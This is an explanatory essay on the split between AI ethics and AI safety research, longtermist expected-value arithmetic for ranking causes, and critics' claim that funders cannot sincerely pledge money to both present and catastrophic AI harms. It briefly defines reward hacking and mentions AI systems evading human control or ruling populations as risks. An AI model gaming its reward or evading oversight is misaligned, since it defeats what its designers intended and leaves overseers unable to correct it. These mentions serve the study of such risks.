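# Longtermist expected-value reasoning and the promise to fund both present and catastrophic AI harms

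## The dispute over funding for present and catastrophic AI harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Governments have wrongly accused families of fraud based on an algorithm's output, criminals use AI to swindle people, and some workers have lost income to it. Many researchers also think that more capable systems could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Work on present harms and on catastrophic risk draws partly on the same donors, public budgets and attention, and people disagree about how to divide these resources.

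A common view is that present and catastrophic AI harms both deserve work and money. Critics reply that some large donors cannot sincerely hold this view. These donors compare causes by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability, and some also include people who may live in the far future. The critics say present harms carry almost no weight in this calculation.

### Two research communities

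AI ethics usually refers to research on the effects of AI systems already in use. Its subjects include bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. AI safety, in its narrower sense, is research on what happens if AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control, and on how to keep such systems serving human purposes. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work on the safety side, treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis. He objects to the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years.

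AI ethics grew out of older academic work on technology and society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum once companies and governments deployed AI and the damage became visible. Its two main conferences date from 2018: the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

AI safety has different origins. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this concern into an agenda of engineering problems such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence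 of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

The two communities rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers by how much each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. Ordinary specialisation probably explains much of this disengagement, since extinction has little relevance to a paper on bias in credit scoring. The open quarrel has mostly taken place in letters, newspapers and social media.

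### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The letter angered researchers who had spent years working on harms the AI industry was already causing.

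One of them was Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google and whose work the letter cited. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". She and her co-authors on the cited paper also issued a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It was posted by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of the co-authors founded, with a summary that attributes the harms to the people and corporations who deploy automated systems. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, made the usual complaint in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She said that attention to hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation and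 enforcement that people need now. Other critics objected to the beliefs of the letter's organisers and supporters. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* recounts that these critics linked many of them to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a second text, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also includes a line on the need to address harms that people already suffer. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told O'Brien of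 the Associated Press that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address potential catastrophes.

Within weeks, the executive committee of FAccT published its own statement, which more than 250 members of that community signed. The signatories pointed to algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that make manipulation worse, and they asked policymakers to use the tools that years of research had already produced. Two former White House AI advisers also signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

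Bristow and colleagues describe complaints about money as well as attention. Ethics researchers believe that existential risk draws money and talent at the expense of people whom AI is hurting today, and that the safety community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential positions. Some safety researchers deny this imbalance and complain that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophe without a sound argument. They argue that if the danger is real, working only on algorithmic harms is futile.

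Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to make room, but such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is not neutral, but he is right that the charge of distraction assumes a fixed amount of attention and money. Alarm about one kind of harm might instead increase the total available for both, and a few studies have tried to find out whether it does.

By 2024 the argument had reached public institutions. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) concerns a letter about the new US government AI Safety Institute from civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla. The groups wanted the institute to consider the full range of algorithmic harms and not neglect well-known ones in favor of emerging worries. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues,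 in part, that the more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources.

Much of the dispute is a disagreement about facts. Bristow and colleagues think one of the main differences is how probable each side considers an AI that nobody can control. Someone who puts that probability near zero needs no special moral theory to prefer work on present harms. Moral theory matters for a donor who thinks the catastrophe has some real chance and has to decide how much weight to give it.

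### Expected value, longtermism and the choice of causes

The standard tool for that decision is expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one raffle ticket in 200 wins $100 and the others win nothing, a ticket has an expected value of 50 cents, so it is a poor buy at $1. With a $1,000 prize, the same slim chance has an expected value of $5.

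The philosopher Huw Price suggests as a rule of thumb that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses commercial aviation as a benchmark, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. His argument can rest on the eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations.

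Longtermists also count everyone who might live in the future. Far more people could live then than live now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, so counting them makes the possible loss enormously larger. Strong longtermism is a more demanding view. It holds that in the most important decisions, the best option depends mainly on effects in the far future.

Many people who work on catastrophic AI risk are not longtermists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to treat safety practitioners as uniformly committed to strong longtermism. The 2023 extinction statement doesn't require that commitment either, and its signatories included specialists in pandemics, nuclear science and climate change. A person who expects dangerous AI within ten years can fear for people already alive. Still, longtermism and concern about AI catastrophe often go together. *How many people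 are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, starts from the impression that people who worry about AI risk tend strongly to be longtermists. Its author finds this odd, because the philosophical case for longtermism is largely independent of what AI will do in the coming decades. Someone might reject longtermism, for instance by giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive, and still think an AI catastrophe likely.

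Expected value also underlies some philanthropy. Most donors give to causes they know or care about personally, but effective altruists and some large foundations close to them first ask which causes offer the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, works this way, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, for purposes as different as malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare. According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), it aims the vast majority of its AI funding at catastrophic risk.

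In the announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) lists three criteria for choosing a cause. Importance is how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the cause already attracts, and tractability is how much additional money could achieve. Lead poisoning did well on all three. It contributes to about a million deaths a year, and donors were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. In Bangladesh, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric.

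Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison and the judgement of its staff for grants meant to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because nobody can directly measure a small fall in that probability the way staff can measure lead in blood.

### What a promise to address both can mean

Safety researchers and scholars have often called the choice between present and catastrophic harms a false one. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) write that it is vital both to address ongoing harms and to anticipate emerging risks, and that "this is not a question of either/or". Members of the Institute for Advanced Study's AI Policy and Governance Working Group agree that present-day harms and neglected risks on the horizon both "warrant urgent attention". The group includes Hendrycks and the safety donor Jaan Tallinn, but also Deborah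 Raji and Solon Barocas, who are known for their work on algorithmic accountability and fairness.

Brauner and Chan (2023) both helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, and the objection they heard most was that it distracted from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they answer that present and catastrophic harms share root causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI do exactly what they intend. For example, a health system in the United States wanted an algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Another cause is the pressure to deploy systems quickly and cheaply with little accountability. They blame this pressure for the Dutch tax authority's false fraud accusations, which pushed tens of thousands of families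 into poverty, and they expect it to lead people to give more powerful systems ever more control.

People who make statements like these can be promising quite different things. The weakest promise is that the speaker believes present harms and catastrophic risk both matter. Anyone can hold both beliefs, and neither weakens the other. The working group's agreement is mostly of this sort.

A speaker may also promise to pursue measures that reduce both present and catastrophic harms. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day detect a system that evades human control. They also want more democratic oversight of computing power and data, and human oversight of critical decisions. If a measure reduces both kinds of harm, a funder can pay for it without choosing between them. Such measures cover only part of the field, and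 Brauner and Chan accept that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

The strongest form of the promise is to fund work on both present and catastrophic harms, including work that addresses only one of them. A dollar that pays for an audit of hiring software cannot also pay for research on controlling superhuman systems. Price, who asks why people should not care about both, admits that people must choose because time and money are limited. General calls for more funding often don't say how to make this choice. Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but they do not say how to split that third between the two.

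In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose dropping the division between the fields and judging each project on its merits. If a funder measures merit by expected value, however, that rule does not guarantee any funding for work on present harms.

The charge of insincerity concerns the promise to fund work on both present and catastrophic AI harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how people in one camp can invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping their own priorities unchanged. This is harder to do with a budget than with stated beliefs or shared measures, because a funder has to allocate a specific amount to each cause. The critics argue that a consistent longtermist would have to allocate close to nothing to present harms.

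## How expected-value arithmetic makes present harms look negligible

The critics' argument rests on a calculation that longtermists have published in several versions. They estimate how many people could live in the future, multiply that number by the amount a project lowers the chance of extinction, and compare the result with the number of people the same money would save today. Even if a project barely lowers the risk, the expected number of lives it saves can be thousands of times larger.

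### Bostrom's estimates of the future population

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that with advanced technology, enormous numbers of people could live happily around other stars, so with every year of delay in settling space, a great many possible people never get to live. He concluded that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should still accept a very long delay in return for a slightly better chance that humanity survives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses 1% or less of the future, while extinction loses all of it.

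Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument works without space travel. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then has the same expected value as saving 100 million people. Bostrom also gave a figure of 10⁵² lives for a future with space settlement and minds that run on computers. Even a 1% chance that this figure is right gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives.

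Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also end all future history. Bostrom then plotted the world's population over the past century. The world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show on the line, so a harm to a single family, such as a false accusation of benefit fraud, would not show at all.

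From this Bostrom derived a rule he called "maxipok" for people who want to help humanity impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. He thought altruism too scarce to "fritter" away on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". But he called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, since people clearly have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

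### Comparing ways to spend money

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare work on such risks with the best ways to help people alive today. Their benchmark is distributing bed nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near term.

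They then calculated the benefit of reducing several risks, using three estimates of the future population. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds, and their low estimate is 10¹⁸. The most cautious, 10¹⁴, assumes that people never leave Earth and humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

| Expected lives gained per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
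|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the cautious estimate, bed nets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparation narrowly. Only AI safety work still beats bed nets, and its figure is largely guesswork. Greaves and MacAskill start from surveys in which experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and they lower this to 0.1% to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They think it would be unreasonable to choose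 numbers so low that bed nets win, but they accept that others disagree. David Thorstad, for example, argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) derive the figure of 10¹⁴ more simply in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival would mean 10¹⁷ lives. A 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives, or 100 trillion. They think it would be hubris to be more than 99.9% confident that humanity will not last that long.

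### A worked example

In an invented example, a funder has $1 billion and two ways to spend it. Research on catastrophic AI risk would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Work on present AI harms would save 200,000 people now, at $5,000 each. Nobody has measured either effect, and the only figure taken from elsewhere is the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives.

A cut of 0.01 percentage points is one chance in 10,000, so the research is worth 10¹⁰, or ten billion, expected future lives. The value ratio, R, is how many times more good one cause does than the other for the same spending:

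R = (10¹⁴ × 0.0001) ÷ ($1 billion ÷ $5,000) = 10¹⁰ ÷ 200,000 = 50,000

Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI give a ratio of 4,000 with the same future population. The ratio in the invented example is higher because research there is ten times as effective and saving a life today costs slightly more.

The funder does not need much confidence in these numbers to favor the research. If the research were a thousand times less effective, R would still be 50. The research would stay ahead until its effect on the risk fell below 0.0000002 percentage points. With the original effectiveness and 10²⁴ future lives instead of 10¹⁴, R would be 500 trillion.

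The example is generous to present harms because it assumes that a life can be saved for $5,000, which is close to what the best malaria charities achieve. Much of the work on present AI harms does not aim to save lives. An audit of hiring software might help people get jobs they deserve. Before a funder could put that benefit into the formula, someone would have to decide how many such jobs are worth as much as a life.

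### Short-run effects as tie-breakers

In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill concluded from this kind of reasoning that people evaluating their options can often begin by ignoring all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers".

They argue that a 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected future of ten million years, 100,000 times as long as the next century. The best long-run action therefore does more good overall if its effect in an average year is more than a hundred-thousandth of what the best short-run action achieves per year.

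A tie-breaker decides between options that are otherwise about equally good. Suppose the funder in the example finds two research programmes that both cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and the second also saves 200,000 people today. The funder should choose the second. But if the first programme's risk reduction were 0.002% larger, the extra benefit to future people would cancel out all 200,000 lives. Nobody can estimate the effects of research that precisely, so whether those people are saved would depend on a difference too small to detect.

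The 2021 version omits the sentence about tie-breakers. In it, Greaves and MacAskill explain that their claims are only comparative and that they do not believe the available near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. They also changed the scope of their thesis from "a wide class" of decisions to the most important ones, such as how to spend money with no restriction on the cause. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

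The newer definition mostly changes the tone. Someone who accepts it can still find the best options by looking first at far-future effects alone. A reader who compared the versions in *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update* also thought the new definition served much the same purpose as the old one, only more clearly. In an essay for a general audience published the same year, Greaves and colleagues write that short-term effects matter "primarily as mediators of long-term effects".

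The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) quotes the then-forthcoming chapter's thesis: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". The 2021 version has the same wording. A critic who quotes the line about tie-breakers is quoting a draft that has since been revised, but the ranking behind the line has not changed.

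### The best option and what a funder ought to do

So far the argument concerns value, meaning which option does the most good in expectation, which is a separate question from what a person ought to do. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a pond and fetch her football. Wading in might do the most good, but many people would say that the passer-by does nothing wrong by refusing. If the child is drowning, however, the passer-by has to go in, because so much is at stake and helping requires so little sacrifice.

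Greaves and MacAskill use the same reasoning to move from which options are best to what people ought to do. They hold that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. They think decisions about where to give money usually meet these conditions. The step is almost automatic for donors like Shivani, an imaginary philanthropist in the 2019 version who wants to improve the world as much as she can with $10,000. If research on AI risk does the most good, funding it follows from her own aim.

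Other funders have obligations that the formula leaves out. A government whose algorithm wrongly pushed families into poverty owes them compensation, however large R is. A private donor who had no part in that harm may not owe them anything, so the donor's decision depends more on the general argument about stakes.

Some moral theories reject that argument because they do not let tiny benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few. In the example, the research improves humanity's chances by one in 10,000, whereas the work on present harms saves people who would otherwise die. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such theories may rule out too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any particular other person, yet might have had a duty to fight. But they admit in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving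 up a chance to save many identified people. A funder who already knows which patients or families need help faces that choice. The step from value to duty is therefore less secure than the ranking by value, and Greaves and Tarsney limit their longtermist claims to value.

### The assumptions behind the ranking

The ranking depends on counting future lives as much as present ones, an assumption Greaves and MacAskill call nearly essential to their argument. Suppose the funder gives well-being 1% less weight for each year it lies in the future. Even if humanity were certain to last forever, with ten billion lives in every century, all the lives after the next hundred years would together count for fewer than four billion present lives. R would fall from 50,000 to below 2. Greaves and MacAskill answer that moral philosophers almost universally reject this kind of discounting. Economists are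 more divided. In a survey of specialists, 38% favoured a rate of zero or close to it.

The funder also has to place all benefits on one scale. In the formula, a life that would otherwise never begin counts as much as the life of someone who would otherwise die. Bostrom says he makes this assumption for simplicity. Many people reject it. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and that people who never exist cannot be worse off. Most of the ten billion expected lives would then not count in the comparison.

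Greaves and MacAskill reply that, in the case of AI, a hostile system or a dictator who controls one might rule over an enormous population for a very long time. Preventing that would make people's lives better without changing how many people there are, which is good on almost any moral view. This is a sound reason to care about AI risk, but it does not support the figure of 50,000, which is based on extinction. A funder who relied on the reply would have to estimate how likely such a regime is and how bad life under it would be.

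The formula also assumes risk neutrality. It values a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 100 trillion lives the same as saving ten billion for certain. In the example, the funder's $1 billion has a 99.99% chance of making no difference to humanity's survival. Philosophers disagree about whether small probabilities should carry so much weight, and Greaves and MacAskill list this among the weakest points of their case. They also argue that ordinary risk aversion strengthens their case, because someone who especially dislikes terrible outcomes has more reason to prevent them. But a donor who is averse to a different risk, that of achieving nothing with the money, might well prefer to save the 200,000.

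Finally, the reduction in risk has to last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is the hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is less permanent. If the research prevented an AI catastrophe but humanity died out from another cause a century later, it would have secured ten billion lives instead of 100 trillion, and R would be 5.

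The example also ignores how helping people now might affect the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the long-run effects of bed nets in the same way. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people today were also the best way to help people in a million years. But when R is this large, even a slight side effect matters. If the work on present harms also lowered the risk of extinction by 0.0000002 percentage points, its total value would double. Independent audits, which Brauner and Chan recommend for reducing both kinds of harm, could plausibly lower the risk by that much.

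Events other than extinction could also shape the distant future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes strong longtermism seriously but argues against maxipok. It gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. Maxipok favours creating this government, although doing so would cause more harm than good. The paper concludes that longtermists should also try to influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. On this view, a longtermist might fund work against AI surveillance because surveillance could help a dictatorship to last. The people under surveillance today would benefit, but their benefit would add very little to the grant's calculated value.

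### Three meanings of "negligible"

Someone who uses this arithmetic to call present harms "negligible" could mean that these harms rank below catastrophic ones, that they get none of any additional money, or that they do not matter.

If its assumptions hold, the calculation implies that present harms rank lower. With R at 50,000, the research does far more expected good than work on present harms, and moderate changes to the numbers do not reverse the ranking.

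The ranking alone does not imply that present harms get no money at the margin, meaning that the next dollar always goes elsewhere. The funder must also aim only to maximise this one measure of good, have no other obligations, and be free to move money between causes. R must be above 1 for the next dollar, given what everyone has already spent. Even then, the conclusion covers only that dollar. Present harms would receive nothing from the whole budget only if research stayed ahead down to the last dollar, and each further dollar usually does less good than the one before. Greaves and Tarsney similarly write that, for society as a whole, the standard argument for longtermism applies to spending near its current level and leaves open how quickly the advantage would shrink if spending grew.

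R compares two benefits, so no value of R can show that present harms do not matter. If the funder learned that the future would probably hold a thousand times as many people, R would rise to 50 million, but the work on present harms would still save 200,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill accept this when they say that near-term benefits are not small in absolute terms. If research on AI risk had no room for more money, the funder would have as strong a reason as anyone else to spend the $1 billion on saving those people.

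## The critics' argument that a pledge to fund both cannot be sincere

For years, critics of longtermism have written that its arithmetic gives almost no weight to people who are suffering now. Most were attacking philosophers, a social movement or the technology industry, and their usual examples were climate change and global poverty. Few discussed what AI funders promise, so readers have to assemble the full argument against a pledge to fund both present and catastrophic AI harms from several texts.

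### What the critics have written

The best-known critic is Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million people alive today, and the other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point. The two buttons have the same expected value, so Torres concludes that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. Torres also quotes their line about short-run effects as tie-breakers and Bostrom's remark about "feel-good projects". Torres argues that Bostrom's reasoning makes every philanthropic cause except existential risk a waste of resources. That would include work on present AI harms, although the article is mainly about climate change.

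Torres connects these ideas to donors, opening the article with Jaan Tallinn, the safety donor and Skype co-founder. Tallinn said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Torres considers whether this is just a rich man playing down a danger that won't hurt him, but thinks the deeper explanation is longtermism.

A few months later, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, credited Torres with showing that a focus on existential risk can shrink other current problems "to almost nothing" (*The Hinge of History*, 2021). He was responding to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large AI funder. But Singer noted that Karnofsky had drawn no ethical conclusion except that people should take the stakes seriously, and did not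 accuse anyone of insincerity. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now.

In a later paper, Torres and Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, group longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that these ideologies have motivated much of the funding for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The summary lists Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the billionaires behind the movements. If Gebru and Torres are right, some donors who say they care about present AI harms have also supported the ideas that help cause those harms.

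The philosopher Alice Crary makes a similar charge. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, writes that longtermists let the sheer number of future people drown out current moral problems. Crary (2026) applies this to AI in a talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, describing "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale" by technology leaders who present the race to build AGI as philanthropy. She says longtermism gives them an excuse to overlook the exploitation of workers, biased algorithms and heavy energy use. She mainly criticizes the companies that build AI, rather than grantmakers who fund safety research.

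A position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, comes closest to making the whole argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this becomes impossible once longtermists multiply probabilities across endless future generations, because longtermists then cannot treat present harms "as comparably important" without giving up their quantitative method. They mention Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety as a sign of where this reasoning leads, but they do not examine any promise to fund both causes or call a funder dishonest.

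The strongest suspicion of dishonesty appears in a study of effective altruism as a movement, Gleiberman's (2023) *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. She spent four years reading the movement's forums, websites and internal guides, and draws on 4,836 texts. She argues that the movement has always shown the public and new recruits its work on global poverty, which earns it credibility, while its core members care most about AI and existential risk, and that vague phrases such as "doing good" cover both. A critic could similarly suspect AI funders of using their work on present harms to earn credibility while caring most about catastrophic ones.

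### The argument in six steps

None of these critics sets out the complete argument. The version below is a reconstruction:

1. The funder scores all its options by expected value on a single scale.
2. On that scale, work on catastrophic AI risk does enormously more good per dollar than work on present AI harms, so the value ratio, R, is enormous.
3. The funder spends its money according to this ranking.
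4. Present harms therefore get money only as a tie-breaker, or when the money serves some other end, such as the funder's reputation.
5. A sincere pledge to fund both requires giving to both even when that costs the top priority something.
6. The pledge is therefore insincere.

Loi and colleagues come close to stating the first three steps. The tie-breaker idea comes from Torres's quotation, and the concern about reputation comes from Gleiberman and Crary. No critic states step 5, but the argument is incomplete without it because the earlier steps only describe how a funder divides its money.

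The critics themselves reject the single scale. Crary regards sums over future populations as meaningless, and Loi and colleagues think such sums give guesses a false precision. The critics can still use the scale consistently in their argument, because they are holding funders to the funders' own standards. But the argument has no force against a funder who does not hold those standards.

The invented funder with $1 billion shows why the argument is tempting. Suppose it pledges a tenth of its budget to present harms, and the $100 million saves 20,000 people. If every dollar of research does equal good, spending that money on research instead would have cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth a billion expected future lives. By its own calculation, the funder gives up a billion expected lives to save 20,000 people. It is reasonable to doubt that people who believed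 these numbers would keep such a promise.

### The quarrel over Torres's quotations

Much of the evidence that funders think this way comes from philosophy papers, and longtermists object to how Torres uses them. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, is the fullest reply and accuses Torres of quoting selectively.

One example is Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Torres leaves out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what one moral theory implies, and the post adds that he does not hold that theory. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres omits the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps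 regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

The post's most serious complaint concerns the philosopher Nick Beckstead. According to Torres, Beckstead claims that people should care more about those in rich countries than those in poor ones. In the passage Torres quotes, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead makes the narrower claim that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the distant future, other things being equal, because such countries produce more innovation. The post points out that other things are not equal, since money goes much further in poor countries. Crary reports that Beckstead later added a note to the thesis, denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. She objects that he has not withdrawn the reasoning.

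These corrections are fair, and a reader should check Torres's quotations before relying on them. But some evidence remains. Bostrom's warning against frittering away altruism was his own advice, and Greaves and MacAskill dropped the line about tie-breakers but still defend the ranking behind it.

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* also objects more broadly that Torres treats statements in academic papers as direct advice on what to do. The post jokes that if readers treated all philosophy that way, they would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys, a reference to thought experiments in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by letting it kill one.

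The comparison works better for some papers than for others. Greaves and MacAskill wrote about how to spend money and estimated the lives gained per $100. Critics also answer that the philosophers who write these papers advise donors. According to Crary, MacAskill advised Longview Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He left the Future Fund the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. According to Current Affairs, Beckstead had overseen tens of millions of dollars in funding for the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded. Crary also found that grants made in 2022 by Longview, the Future Fund and "the longtermism-wing of Open Philanthropy" broadly matched the priorities in recent books by MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord.

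The critics are right that these papers are more than idle theory, but a funder can share the papers' priorities without calculating as step 1 describes. For example, someone who fears that AI will kill people alive today would also pay for research on controlling it. Crary's description implies that Open Philanthropy had other wings, which is hard to reconcile with a single ranking for its whole budget.

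The critics also question whether longtermists are candid. In Salon (2022), Torres separates the "moderate" longtermism of MacAskill's popular book from a "radical" kind. Crary notes that MacAskill treats existential risk as a moral priority when he writes for the public, but as *the* moral priority in his scholarly work. If donors do the same, their public promises may hide what they believe. But this distinction also limits the argument, because a funder who holds only the moderate view thinks the far future is one important cause among several, and can also fund work on present harms without contradicting itself.

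### What the ranking leaves for present harms

Defenders of the pledge disagree about which step to reject. Some deny step 1 because they are uncertain which moral view is right and do not want to score every option by just one. Others deny both the single scale in step 1 and the single ranking in step 3, and divide their budget among several worldviews, each with its own standard. People who worry about AI catastrophe mainly for the sake of those alive today deny step 2, because R falls sharply when the distant future is left out. Those who appeal to neglectedness and diminishing returns say that step 4 does not follow, because catastrophic risk may be the best use of the first dollar but not of the last.

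A donor can also apply the formula to only part of its giving. The philosopher Jeff Sebo describes effective altruism as a practical project, unlike utilitarianism, which is a theory of how everyone ought to act. In *Esoteric Altruism* (2023), he explains that people may take up the project as much or as little as they like, alongside other commitments and within moral limits such as respect for rights. A foundation could therefore compare most of its grants by expected value and still set some money aside to repair a harm that its founders' company had caused. Step 3 would be false of that foundation, even if its staff accepted every figure in the ranking.

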